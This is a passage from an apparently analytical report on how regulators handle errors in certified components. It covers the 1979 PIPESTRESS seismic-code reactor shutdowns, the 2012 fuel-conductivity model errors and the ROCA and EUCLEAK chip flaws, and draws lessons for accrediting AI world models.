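On 13 March, Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor office, ordered Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia into cold shutdown within 48 hours. Surry 2 was already shut down for repairs, and Beaver Valley's owner had suspended operation on 9 March. In the Surry orders, Denton (1979) wrote that the firm had used the same revision of the same program for Surry as for Beaver Valley, so a similar problem was likely there. The owners could restart the reactors only after recalculating all affected safety systems with a program without the error and repairing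 anything that failed.

Denton's main concern was redundancy. A reactor has several safety systems so that one can fail without causing a disaster, but an earthquake shakes all of them at once, and PIPESTRESS might have left weak pipes in any of them. The NRC explained in its *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* that a single earthquake could break the reactor's cooling circuit and also disable the emergency system meant to handle the break. The flaw in the program was therefore a common cause both across the several plants it affected and within each plant, where it could defeat the backups together with the equipment they backed up.

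### How far the NRC had checked the program

PIPESTRESS wasn't an accredited component in the strict sense. The NRC's accounts from 1979 mention approval of plants whose designers had used the program, but not of the program itself. When regulators first reviewed those plants, they had no official guidance on how to combine earthquake loads, and engineering firms used at least three methods, including the faulty one. Regulators issued guidance in December 1974, but the NRC told Senator Hart that its staff had not gone back to check whether earlier plants had used unacceptable methods.

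The staff had seen the broader danger. In 1973 they noticed that stress programs were multiplying, and in 1974 they began planning benchmark problems, which are standard test cases with known solutions. The first five were published in December 1977. None of this work had caught the error in PIPESTRESS by the time the valves led to its discovery.

At the NRC's *Briefing on Seismic Design Capability of Operating Reactors* (1979), L. C. Shao, an official helping with the earthquake work, told the commissioners that "in the past, we only did an audit review" of computer programs. A detailed review of one plant's calculations would cost millions of dollars, and the industry had hundreds of people doing this work, far more than the NRC could assign. An authority that accredits world models for AI may well be in the same position.

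One team outside the normal licensing process had examined the method but misunderstood it. The Reactor Safety Study, a large government assessment of nuclear accident risk, used Surry as its model plant. Its reviewers wrote that the designers had combined forces incorrectly, but they believed the program ignored the forces' signs when adding them. That would have overestimated the load, so they judged the results to be on the safe side. Running one example with loads of opposite sign would have revealed their mistake. The NRC later cited an estimate that the newly found earthquake deficiencies made a core melt three to four times as likely as the study had calculated.

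### Five programs with the same mistake

Denton's orders covered only the plants that Stone & Webster had named. On 14 April the NRC sent *Bulletin 79-07* (1979) to every power reactor with an operating licence or construction permit. Owners of operating plants had ten days to state whether any program used for their safety piping added loads with their signs, and to list the systems affected. They also had to provide the relevant program code, explain how the program had been checked, and estimate how well the plant could withstand an earthquake in the meantime. Owners of plants under construction had 45 days.

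The search found the method at 25 operating reactors, including the original five. The NRC's October 1979 list also includes four reactors under construction. About half of the operating plants had used the method extensively. Others had used it for a few pipes, and at Point Beach in Wisconsin it affected only cooling lines for radioactive waste equipment, which operators could isolate.

Five programs contained the error: SHOCK 2, which was part of PIPESTRESS; ADLPIPE, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little; Westinghouse's WESTDYN; General Electric's DAPS; and the Franklin Institute's PIPDYN 2. At the briefing, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky said he found it odd that so many expert organizations had made the same error. The staff could partly explain it, because Westinghouse had built WESTDYN from ADLPIPE. As far as they knew, though, separate groups had written SHOCK 2, DAPS and PIPDYN 2. Shao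 thought the error arose because the whole subject had been new and people were trying out different methods.

This case suggests that comparing independent programs may not catch errors in a world model. Like the teams that followed the same flawed paper on Bulletproofs, two of these programs could have agreed on a load of 20 for the support in the example. The comparison with NUPIPE worked because its developers had adopted the newer method.

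In 1979 the NRC still accepted any one of three kinds of evidence for programs that analyse structures other than piping: a long history of use, agreement with a similar independent program, or agreement with hand calculations or experiments. A history of use would have favoured ADLPIPE, which dated from the late 1960s and, according to Arthur D. Little, was for years the only publicly available program of its kind. An experiment would have given the best protection, because a shaking-table test measures a structure's response without relying on a rule for combining loads.

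### Repairs and restarts

Before trusting the replacement programs, the NRC checked them much more thoroughly than PIPESTRESS had ever been checked. It had the owners or their contractors solve its benchmark problems, which Brookhaven National Laboratory had solved separately. The laboratory also recalculated one real piping problem from each affected plant, and NRC staff read parts of the program code.

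The table gives the result for each reactor. The costs are the NRC's figures for replacement electricity, after subtracting the nuclear fuel saved.

| Reactor | Piping calculated with the faulty method | NRC permission to restart (1979) | Net cost per day of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 19 lines | 24 May | $450,000 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | extensive | August | $160,000 |
| FitzPatrick | extensive | 14 August | $330,000 |
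| Surry 1 | extensive | 22 August | $340,000 |
| Surry 2 | extensive | still closed for steam generator repairs in October | not estimated |

After the recalculation, Beaver Valley needed to change six pipe supports, add three snubbers and reinforce at least one pipe branch. Many other supports passed only after engineers left out of their calculations a load that the current engineering code no longer required. The plant had to withstand ground acceleration of 0.125 g, an eighth of the acceleration of gravity. The NRC estimated that about 95% of the calculated stresses and loads would have stayed within their limits at that level even without the repairs. Some of the other 5% might have stayed within their limits only up to 0.05 g, 40% of the required level. Exceeding a design limit doesn't mean that a pipe breaks, because the limits include a margin.

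At Surry, the plant as built was a bigger problem than the program. In June the staff told the commissioners that 11 of 42 piping problems recalculated in Boston had needed hardware repairs. Of the nine they had studied in detail, seven were due to differences between the plant and its drawings, and they could attribute only one to the way the program added loads. Other plants had missing supports, undersized supports, and pipes with a bend where the drawing showed a straight run. The staff knew of 11 operating reactors with significant differences of this kind, and the NRC required every plant to look for them.

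PIPESTRESS had thus used the wrong method to calculate loads for pipes that in some places differed from the drawings. In the terms used for AI certificates, the model M was flawed, and the system S in the theorem did not quite match the real one. The second fault was found only because the first led people to inspect the pipes. An authority that reruns a corrected model on the original description of each system will miss such faults, so it would do well to inspect a sample of the real systems at the same time.

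The newer program, NUPIPE, also had a defect. In December 1979 the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-36* (1979) warned that it could mix up twisting and bending loads at one end of a pipe elbow, which might make the calculated stress too high or too low. This happened only when four conditions coincided, so it was much less serious than the error that NUPIPE had helped to expose.

The follow-up continued long after the reactors restarted. Parameter, Inc.'s *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07*, a contractor's review of the owners' responses, found that the NRC could close the matter for 111 of 124 facilities and proposed further work on the remaining 13.

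### Fuel that conducts heat less well as it ages

The 2012 case concerned uranium fuel pellets, which sit inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, with water flowing past outside. A pellet produces heat throughout its volume, so its centre is hotter than its surface. For a solid cylinder with even heating, the temperature difference is q/(4πk), where q is the heat produced per unit of length and k is the thermal conductivity, a measure of how easily heat flows through the material. If k falls by a third, the difference grows by half.

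Radiation lowers the fuel's thermal conductivity, k, as the fuel ages. At the same power, older fuel is therefore hotter inside and stores more heat. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, that stored heat flows into the cladding and makes it hotter than a calculation with fresh-fuel conductivity would predict. NRC regulations require the calculated peak cladding temperature in such an accident to stay at or below 2,200°F, about 1,200°C, because the fuel rods become susceptible to damage above that temperature.

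The NRC had approved models for calculating this temperature, including a "realistic" Westinghouse model that many plants used. In this respect, the case is closer to accreditation than the PIPESTRESS case. The NRC alerted the industry to the loss of conductivity in a notice on 8 October 2009. The effect on actual plants was still unclear in December 2011, when Westinghouse told the NRC about an analysis for one plant. Accounting for the loss could raise the calculated peak temperature by more than 100°F.

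On 16 February 2012 the NRC sent formal letters about eleven reactors: Beaver Valley 1 and 2, Braidwood 2, Byron 2, Catawba 1 and 2, Cook 1 and 2, Kewaunee, and McGuire 1 and 2. According to the NRC's announcement the next day, these were the Westinghouse customers' reactors with a reported peak above 2,000°F, so an increase of this size could bring them close to the limit or over it. Another 23 plants that used the Westinghouse models received copies for information.

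The owners had until 19 March to show that they still met the regulations. Otherwise the NRC's staff would recommend restrictions on how the reactors operated. In an email to the operator of another plant, an NRC official wrote that the agency would use the answers to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke licences (Lyon, 2012, *10 CFR 50.54(f) Letter Courtesy Copies RE Thermal Conductivity Degradation*). In the meantime the reactors kept running. A Westinghouse spokesperson said the public did not need to be concerned, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NRC Asks Owners of 11 Westinghouse Fueled Nuclear Plants*.

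A defect report on TACO3 and GDTACO, two fuel programs from another supplier, AREVA, described the same omission with a worse result. Once AREVA corrected the conductivity in the programs, the calculated temperature went above 2,200°F, according to the NRC's summary, reproduced in Three Mile Island Alert's *ECCS Computer Codes wrong for Davis Besse and TMI and Oconee*. The affected plants included all three Oconee reactors, Arkansas Nuclear One 1 and Three Mile Island 1. Because two competing suppliers had left out the same physics, a plant owner could not have avoided the problem simply by choosing the other supplier.

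### The rule for errors in an approved model

The NRC didn't have to improvise in 2012, because a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.46(a)(3) sets out what happens when somebody finds an error in an approved model of emergency cooling. The plant's owner must estimate how much the error changes the calculated peak temperature. What the owner does next depends on the size of the change:

| Effect of the error | What the owner must do |
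|---|---|
| The calculated temperature changes, but by no more than 50°F in total | Report the error and its estimated effect at least once a year |
| The change is more than 50°F, from one error or from several together | Report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action to show compliance |
| The corrected result breaks a safety limit, such as 2,200°F | Report it as a safety event and propose immediate steps to comply |

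To decide whether several changes together exceed 50°F, the owner must add their absolute values. If one correction raises the temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 40°F, the net change is zero, but the total is 80°F and the owner must report within 30 days. Without this rule, two large errors could cancel without prompting anyone to check whether the model was still reliable. PIPESTRESS allowed loads to cancel in a similar way.

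The rule seems a good template for accredited world models in general. Users of the model must work out how an error affects their own case, the regulator gets a steady record of small errors, and only large errors require urgent action. The approach depends on everyone being able to express an error's effect as a single number, such as a temperature.

It also works only as fast as people produce the estimates. More than two years passed between the NRC's 2009 notice and the letters of 2012, while plants ran on models known to leave something out. The NRC's reactor chief, Eric Leeds, complained in the announcement that Westinghouse needed to do more to account for the effect in its programs. At least some of the operation that the bound was supposed to justify had already taken place when the bound was produced.

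### One plant's sum

Catawba 1 in South Carolina shows how an estimate of this kind works. In an annual report to the NRC, Annacone (2013), in *Report Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.46*, lists each correction to the plant's calculated peak temperature:

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | | 2,028°F |
| Five earlier errors (8 + 20 + 59 + 25 + 5) | +117°F | 2,145°F |
| Loss of conductivity | +15°F | 2,160°F |
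| Newer version of the fuel program | −75°F | 2,085°F |

The result is 115°F below the limit. For reporting purposes, the sizes of the two latest changes are added, giving 15 + 75 = 90°F. This exceeds the 50°F threshold even though the net effect was to lower the temperature. The plant's operator, Duke Energy, submitted its 30-day report in March 2012, and the NRC's staff accepted the estimate that November.

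The 15°F increase is much smaller than Westinghouse's 100°F or more. In this calculation, the cladding temperature peaks twice while emergency water refills the reactor. The loss of conductivity raised the first peak by 114°F but the second by only 15°F, and the second peak set the plant's official figure. The estimate also accounted for the drop in power from the most heavily loaded fuel as it ages. If the second peak had also risen by 114°F, the total would have been 2,184°F, only 16°F below the limit.

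The −75°F correction deserves some suspicion. Without it, the peak would have been 2,160°F, still acceptable but only 40°F below the limit. Duke had a sound reason to include it, since the conductivity estimate used the newer version of the fuel program and needed a consistent starting point. But the plant's official temperature was lower after the discovery of a dangerous omission than before it. A regulator should check a favourable correction at least as carefully as the error it offsets.

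Owners also use up safety margin for other purposes. At the sister plant McGuire, the same sum includes another 16°F for a small increase in the reactors' power, which brings the total to 2,101°F. A margin that looks large when an authority grants the certificate may be much smaller by the time somebody finds an error in the model.

The limit can also be wrong. Separate research on how cladding becomes brittle gave the NRC grounds to revise some of the criteria in the same regulation. According to the NRC's *ECCS Performance Safety Assessment and Audit Report* (2011), its staff again concluded that operating reactors had enough margin. They relied on measurements of real cladding, realistic fuel power histories, and cautious assumptions elsewhere in the calculations.

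### Why five reactors stopped and eleven kept running

Let T be the value the model predicts, L the safety limit, and B an upper bound on the model's error. If T + B is no greater than L, the system meets the limit despite the error. This argument, called bounding the error, makes it reasonable to keep the system running while somebody improves the model.

In 2012 engineers had rough numbers for all three quantities. The limit L was 2,200°F, each plant had its own calculated temperature T, and the error's effect seemed to be somewhat over 100°F. The NRC could see at once that plants below 2,000°F probably had enough margin and that the eleven above it might not. The bound on the effect came from one early analysis and was uncertain, so the NRC asked for estimates specific to each plant.

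In March 1979 nobody had a value for B. When two loads nearly cancel in the calculation, the true load can be any multiple of the calculated one, so engineers could infer little about the margin from the calculated load. The quick recalculation in Boston, done to find out how serious the problem was, showed that some pipes were already over the limit.

The consequences also differed. In 1979 an earthquake might have both started an accident and disabled the emergency cooling, while in 2012 it was uncertain how hot the fuel would get in an accident if the emergency cooling worked.

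The other 1979 plants support this explanation. The faulty method had also been used extensively at Brunswick 1 and 2 in North Carolina and Indian Point 3 in New York, but the NRC allowed them to operate before their recalculations were complete. Their owners had shown that cautious assumptions elsewhere in the calculations compensated for the error. Brunswick's owner had voluntarily shut down both reactors during the discussions. The NRC thus treated the same error differently depending on whether the owner could show that its effect was limited.

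An authority could bound the robot arm's gravity error in the same way. The arm can actually gain 0.05 metres per second between readings, so lowering every cut-off speed from 0.23 to 0.20 would keep the arms within 0.25 while engineers wrote a better model. Many specifications for AI systems don't allow this kind of adjustment. A system either reveals a password or doesn't, so a proof that it never does has no margin to compare with the error. Some assumptions, such as how pilots would react to a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, are hard to express as a number with a reliable bound. A flaw in a model that relies on such an assumption would put an authority in the NRC's position of March 1979.

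### Was the 1979 shutdown an overreaction?

Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that the agency did the public far more harm than good. The shutdown came during the Iranian oil crisis, and he estimates that it increased US oil demand by 180,000 barrels a day and cost consumers at least $350 million. He thinks any sane comparison of costs and benefits would have favored keeping the plants running and strengthening the supports, if necessary, at the next planned shutdown. He reports that the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a Senate hearing that nobody had tried to calculate the cost, because the agency's responsibility was safety.

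Devanney's figures seem too high. The NRC's later estimates come to about 75,000 barrels of oil a day, which is lower because Beaver Valley's replacement power came from coal and Surry 2 would have been closed anyway. Multiplying the NRC's daily costs by the length of each shutdown gives roughly $160 million. Devanney also calls PIPESTRESS "NRC approved", but the agency's papers don't support that.

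But $160 million is still a lot of money, and the risk over those months was small. Denton had testified that the chance of an earthquake beyond the design level was between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each of the four sites. That makes the chance of one at one or more of the four sites over five months between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 6,000. Weaker earthquakes are more common, and one could have overloaded the worst supports. On 17 April a magnitude 4.0 earthquake occurred about 10 kilometres from Maine Yankee while the plant was shut. Staff felt it in the control room, but it did no damage. The summing error was later found to account for only one repair among the first 69 piping problems at Surry, which also helps Devanney's case.

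Hendrie gave Congress the NRC's reasons for rejecting milder measures that witnesses for Stone & Webster had proposed. Running at reduced power wouldn't have changed the temperatures and pressures in the pipes, so the stresses would have been just as high. An "earthquake watch" was useless because nobody could predict earthquakes. Extra staff might have helped after an accident, but they couldn't have strengthened a pipe. These are good answers to those proposals, but they don't address Devanney's proposal to accept the risk until the next planned shutdown.

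The accident at Three Mile Island, 15 days after the orders, made the decision look stranger. The reactor was a Babcock & Wilcox design, and the NRC initially let some other reactors of that design keep running. Senator Hart asked why the agency had been stricter about a hypothetical earthquake than about an actual accident. The NRC replied that it had judged the earthquake risk to be at least as high, because one event could defeat all the protection, whereas the accident had required several actions in a particular sequence. After a further review, it temporarily shut the remaining Babcock & Wilcox plants too.

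The initial shutdown order seems defensible, because the NRC had just found overstressed pipes in the one plant it had examined and didn't know how many more there were. The case for keeping the reactors shut weakened as the results came in, and the NRC partly recognized this by considering restarts before all the repairs were finished.

Better records would have made the shutdown less expensive. The NRC at first believed that Maine Yankee had used the faulty method extensively, but it affected only 19 lines. The shutdown lasted ten weeks and cost the plant's owner and customers $450,000 a day. Some of that time was spent finding out which pipes the program had been used for.

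## Certified security chips with a shared flaw: ROCA and EUCLEAK

Security chip certificates are public and often refer to each other, so they provide unusually good data on how many certificates can depend on one component. Researchers have twice found a serious flaw in cryptographic code from the German chip maker Infineon after laboratories had evaluated and certified it. ROCA, published in 2017, let an attacker work out secret keys from public ones. EUCLEAK, published in 2024, let someone with physical access to a device extract its secret key.

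The makers of passports and identity cards build on Infineon's code, and their certificates rely on its certificate. An error in the code therefore spreads much as an error in an accredited checker, specification or world model would, although the code is part of the system S and not one of those components.

### How a card's certificate builds on its chip's

These chips are certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a security target, a document that specifies the product and its security claims. An independent laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national body issues a certificate if it passes. Manufacturers often start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one kind of product, such as electronic passports. Many products therefore share a specification too.

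Evaluation Assurance Levels, from 1 to 7, indicate how rigorous the evaluation was. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, grades the search for vulnerabilities from 1 to 5. At level 5, the laboratory has to consider very capable attackers.

A certificate also depends on the assumptions in the security target. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a certified network camera. According to its certification report, "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, which is where most buyers would expect an attack. The vendor supplied this assumption, which is part of the world model M.

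A smart card is built in layers, with a chip and its cryptographic library at the bottom, an operating system above them, and an application, such as a national identity card, on top. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory usually evaluates the bottom layer first. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) explains that the maker of the next layer then only has to show that it uses the certified layer correctly. This saves a lot of money, since most evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros, but it also gives the people evaluating an identity card little reason to re-examine how its chip generates keys.

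### ROCA: prime numbers with a pattern

An RSA key pair starts with two large prime numbers that the device chooses at random and keeps secret. Their product is part of the public key, which anyone may see. The system is secure because nobody knows a practical way to recover two large random primes from their product.

The primes from Infineon's library weren't random enough. A device that has to choose a prime below a million has 78,498 options, but if an attacker knows that it only picks primes ending in 001, roughly 200 are left. The pattern in Infineon's primes was subtler, and the real attack doesn't try candidates one by one, but it also exploits the reduced number of possible primes. *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*, a set of slides by the flaw's discoverers, Nemec, Sýs and colleagues, connects the pattern to an algorithm called "fast prime".

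The attack needs only the public key, not physical access to the card. CRoCS, the discoverers' research centre at Masaryk University in Brno, describes the attack in its *Public disclosure* as feasible for common key lengths, including 1,024 and 2,048 bits. The affected chips, some dating from 2012, were in smart cards, security tokens and the trusted platform modules (TPMs) that protect keys in laptops. According to Qualys, a security company, the researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and presented the full paper that October.

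The same pattern that made the keys weak also made them easy to recognize. Anyone could use a free tool to check whether a public key came from the faulty library, without knowing anything about chips or certificates. A flawed specification or world model is unlikely to leave such a recognizable mark on the systems it affects.

Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates and guidance. Updating the software wasn't enough, because weak keys generated before the update stayed weak. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), from the team that handles computer security for the EU institutions, recommended replacing vulnerable keys and devices. According to a news report listed in the advisory, the flaw affected 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

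Estonians use these cards to sign documents, deal with the government and vote online. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the digital credentials on the affected cards, and cardholders could renew them over the internet or at a service point. The new credentials used elliptic-curve keys, which don't depend on RSA primes. The state could keep most of the cards in use because they could accept new software and already supported elliptic-curve cryptography.

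### A warning that was hard to use

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues report that large affected parties were supposed to hear about the flaw before the public did, but the Estonian government learned of it only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting.

An earlier warning had gone to every EU member state. On 20 June an affected Austrian e-health provider filed an incident report under the EU's rules on electronic identification. The report named two vulnerable products based on CardOS, a smart card operating system, and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library. It listed the vendor as the company that had assembled the platform, not Infineon, which had made the chip.

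To find out what an expert could have done with this report, Janovsky and colleagues followed the references between certificates. They started from the certificates of the two CardOS products and reached those for two versions of an Infineon chip with version 1.02.013 of its RSA library. More than a hundred other certificates referred to these chips, but the one for Estonia's cards did not, because Estonia used a different certified chip with the same library.

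To find the Estonian certificate, an investigator would have had to identify the library as the shared part, list every chip that contained it, and follow the references from each one. An authority that wants to know which certificates a flaw affects should therefore record each component and version separately, because records of finished products, or even of chips, may not show the connection.

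The ROCA entry in the public vulnerability database gave the right library version but mentioned only TPMs, mostly through lists of affected laptops, although most of Infineon's smart cards were vulnerable too.

### How many certificates one chip can reach

The *sec-certs* project, also at Masaryk University, aims to make such searches routine. Its software downloads all public Common Criteria documents, converts them to text, and looks for certificate numbers. If the documents for product A mention the certificate number of product B, the software records a reference from A to B. In a hand-checked sample of 100 certificates, the software correctly identified 99% of the certificate numbers.

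A reference can mean, for example, that product A contains product B or that A is a newer version of B. In the 2024 study, researchers labelled 400 references by hand and used half of them to train a program to distinguish reuse of a component from a reference to an earlier product. They estimated its error rate at about 10%. They defined a product's reach as the number of other products that depend on it, directly or through a chain of reused components.

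The data, from 1 November 2023, covered 5,394 certified products and 2,712 references. About 62% of smart cards and their chips reused another certified product, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. An Infineon chip carrying the RSA library with the ROCA flaw had the greatest reach, with 77 other products depending on it. The ten products with the greatest reach at that date together affected 23% of all smart cards with valid certificates.

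Products with greater reach tended to have higher assurance levels, although the correlation was weak (0.23). This makes sense, because a chip that many manufacturers rely on justifies a more expensive evaluation.

Tracing references finds more certificates than searching by hand, as four past flaws show. All of them affected certified cryptographic hardware.

| Flaw | Certificates found by hand or text search | Certificates found with sec-certs |
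|---|---|---|
| ROCA | 32 containing the library version number | 16 matched directly, plus 119 that refer to them |
| TPM-Fail | 1 | 6 matching the vulnerable firmware |
| Minerva | 2 | 32 that refer to vulnerable library versions |
| Titan | 11 | 15 more that refer to the vulnerable library |

The comparison somewhat favours the tool because, as its developers acknowledge, they already knew what they were looking for. The larger numbers also count products that are only suspected of being vulnerable. In the case of the Minerva flaw, the library's security target described a secure set of functions and a fast set without protection against certain attacks. The makers of the vulnerable card probably used the fast set by mistake. Another card with the same library could be safe if its developers chose the secure set. As with the two WPA2 proofs, each layer could meet its own requirements while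 the combination failed.

Janovsky and colleagues examined 245 references by hand in clusters of connected products to estimate how often a reference means real exposure. In 69% of these references, the later product contained the whole of the earlier one, so a critical flaw would probably carry over. They left out the largest cluster, with 707 products, because it was too big to check manually. A flaw in a shared component could do the most damage in that cluster, so 69% may not be a good guide to the worst case.

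Counting certificates also doesn't show how many devices each one covers. The researchers trace all of Estonia's vulnerable cards to a single certificate, while another certificate might cover a product that hardly anyone bought. An authority would need sales or deployment figures as well as a map of references.

### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

The second flaw was in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a way of signing data with an elliptic-curve key. Each signature requires a fresh secret number, and the chip performs a kind of division with it. The time this division took depended on the number. A careful attacker could measure that time from the chip's electromagnetic emissions and use it to recover the device's permanent key. A leak through time, power use or emissions instead of the chip's output is called a side channel.

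In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) of the French security company NinjaLab demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. YubiKeys are hard to study from outside, so he first worked on the Feitian A22, a programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip. He later found the same weakness in newer Infineon chips, including a TPM. The team behind the Titan attack had taken a similar route, using public certification reports to find smart cards related to their target. Public references therefore help attackers as well as owners, though an owner who can't see them can't respond.

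The EUCLEAK attack requires physical access to the device and about €11,000 of equipment, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. This makes it much less dangerous than ROCA for most people, though someone protecting a bank or a government ministry might reasonably worry more.

GCVE's database entry *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) covers the YubiKey 5 series with firmware older than 5.7.0 and the YubiHSM 2, a device for protecting servers' keys, with firmware older than 2.4.0. It adds that other products with Infineon's library may be vulnerable. Candid.Technology calls the flaw unfixable, while Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, writes that Infineon quickly patched it. The two claims refer to different devices. New YubiKeys have corrected firmware, but users can't update the firmware on a YubiKey they already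 own, so the only full remedy is to buy a new one.

Estonia had moved its cards from RSA to elliptic-curve keys to escape ROCA. The cards' certificate lists chips from the SLE78 family, which the YubiKey 5 also uses. This is a reason to be careful about a fallback that runs on the same supplier's hardware. It doesn't establish that the cards were vulnerable to EUCLEAK, because they may have used different elliptic-curve code.

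According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Yubikey Side Channel Attack* (2024) quotes a passage saying that the evaluations ran from 2010 to 2024, at AVA_VAN level 4 for TPMs and level 5 for other products, and that there were also slightly fewer than 30 certificate maintenances. These are the discoverer's estimates, and he has some interest in making the discovery sound impressive. Even half as many evaluations missing the flaw would be a poor result.

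If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it was 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. Either each evaluation's chance was much lower or the evaluations weren't independent, and both seem likely. Laboratories test against similar lists of known attacks, and the Common Criteria encourage them to reuse earlier results. The laboratories' detailed methods and findings are confidential, so outsiders can't find out whether 80 teams examined this code or a few did and the rest relied on them. Vendors also pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, which Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues regard as a conflict of interest.

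The evaluations may still have some value. In the *sec-certs* data, products with higher assurance levels had somewhat less severe known vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28), but almost as many of them. The result excludes smart cards because companies in that industry seldom report flaws to the public database.

### Assurance continuity, step by step

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one exact version of a product, and a procedure called assurance continuity covers later changes. The description here follows *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) published between the two cases. National bodies have since moved to a newer edition. Sweden's CSEC, for example, uses version 3.1 of February 2024, according to its *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

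When a developer changes a certified product, it first writes an impact analysis, in which it identifies the certified version, describes each change, and checks which evidence from the original evaluation is affected, such as the design documents, the tests or the vulnerability analysis. The national body then decides whether the change is minor or major.

A minor change has little or no effect on the evidence for the product's security. The national body adds the new version to the existing certificate and publishes a short maintenance report. No laboratory has to retest the product, although one may have to check changes to the way the developer works. Maintenance can generally continue for two years after certification.

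A major change requires an independent laboratory to re-evaluate the product, reusing any earlier results that still apply, and the national body then issues a new certificate. A bug fix can count as either major or minor, because a small correction may have large effects.

Neither route helps if the product has stayed the same and somebody has discovered a new attack. The CCDB document explicitly warns that maintenance gives no assurance against new attacks. For that, the certificate holder can request a reassessment, in which the laboratory that did the original evaluation repeats the search for vulnerabilities. The consequences depend on the result and on whether the holder agrees to publish the report:

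| Result of the reassessment | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| The product still resists attack at its original level | The certificate gets a longer validity period | No change |
| The product no longer does | The certificate keeps its validity, but the level reached becomes public | The certificate loses its validity and moves to the archive |

A product can thus fail its reassessment and still have a valid certificate. *Certificate Validity* (2021), from the CCRA, the body that manages mutual recognition of certificates, treats validity as an administrative matter. It determines things like how long a product appears on the official list, normally five years, and doesn't mean that the product still resists attack. Experts may know this, but a hospital or ministry that checks the list before buying smart cards probably doesn't.

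The procedure also relies on the certificate holder to request a reassessment, and it sends the work back to the laboratory that missed the problem. Using the same laboratory is cheaper because its staff already know the product, but after a flaw like EUCLEAK, an authority might reasonably pay for a different one.

### What happened to the certificates

Nearly 30 maintenance reviews did not reveal EUCLEAK. They were designed only to check whether each change weakened the existing evidence, and the flaw had been there from the start. The full evaluations' failure to find it is more serious, because they included a search for vulnerabilities.

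Nobody can tell from the public lists how many certificates the national bodies withdrew because of ROCA or EUCLEAK. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues point out that the lists don't distinguish a certificate that an authority withdrew from one that expired on schedule. A certificate that disappeared soon after a flaw became public may therefore have just expired. The researchers want authorities to publish the reason whenever a certificate ends, which seems an easy and obvious improvement.

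Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues found another case in which four certificates were archived together after someone discovered a vulnerability. New certificates that reused the old evaluation results soon followed. The certificate later issued for an electronic passport application still cited the compromised components, but the application's security target omitted them. This may have been a clerical error, or the flaw may have come to light between the end of the evaluation and the issue of the certificate.

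When a component's certificate is archived, products that rely on the component can keep their own certificates. On average, active products continued to refer to the component for more than a year after archiving. In the robot arm example, the authority would have withdrawn its approval of the checker but left the arms' certificates on the list.

Some national bodies limit how old the evidence may get. The German and Dutch bodies require the oldest certificate in a composite chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. The researchers found components older than 18 months in 23% of the German cases and 19% of the French ones, but only 1% of the Dutch. Some reassessments may not have been public, so the real figures could be lower.

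The public record of maintenance is also discouraging. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues studied 25 maintenance updates for products in which a vulnerability had become known since certification. In one, the vendor changed the instructions to keep a vulnerable feature switched off, which suggests that the feature was still in the product. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. In several others, the vendor argued that a vulnerability lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave its reasoning in an impact analysis that only the vendor and the national body could read.

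### Stricter duties in the EU since 2024

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EUCC, the EU's own Common Criteria scheme. The Commission amended it with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which has applied since 29 December 2025. The *Documents* page of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already lists at least one certificate issued under the scheme.

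According to the recitals of the 2024 regulation, a certificate holder who learns of a possible vulnerability should analyse its impact. If an attacker could exploit the flaw, the holder should report it to the certification body, which informs the national authority. The report should cover the necessary repairs and any implications for other products. Having to cover other products might have helped Estonia, since somebody would have had to ask in writing where else the RSA library was used.

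An authority can also suspend a certificate if it suspects that the product no longer complies. Suspension restricts how the holder may promote the product and how people may use it, but the certificate remains valid. The holder has to notify buyers, and ENISA publishes the suspension. The authority can therefore act in the first weeks, when it has reason to doubt a product but can't yet justify withdrawing the certificate. The US nuclear regulator had a similar problem in March 1979 and had to choose between letting reactors run and shutting them down.

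The 2025 amendment is clearer than the international procedure about what happens after a failed reassessment. Under the amendment, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. The 2024 rules likewise require a new certificate whenever the scope gets smaller. A vendor can still respond to a flaw by excluding the faulty feature from the evaluation, but it can't keep the old certificate if it does.

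Certification bodies should also monitor whether the protection profiles they have certified still reflect current threats, and they can review a profile without a request from its holder. These arrangements are close to what an authority would need for an accredited specification.

These duties apply only once somebody knows about a flaw, so they would have made the response to EUCLEAK more orderly without speeding up its discovery. Better vulnerability testing might uncover such flaws sooner, and the 2025 amendment updates the technical documents that laboratories must use for smart cards.

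### A certified version or a corrected one

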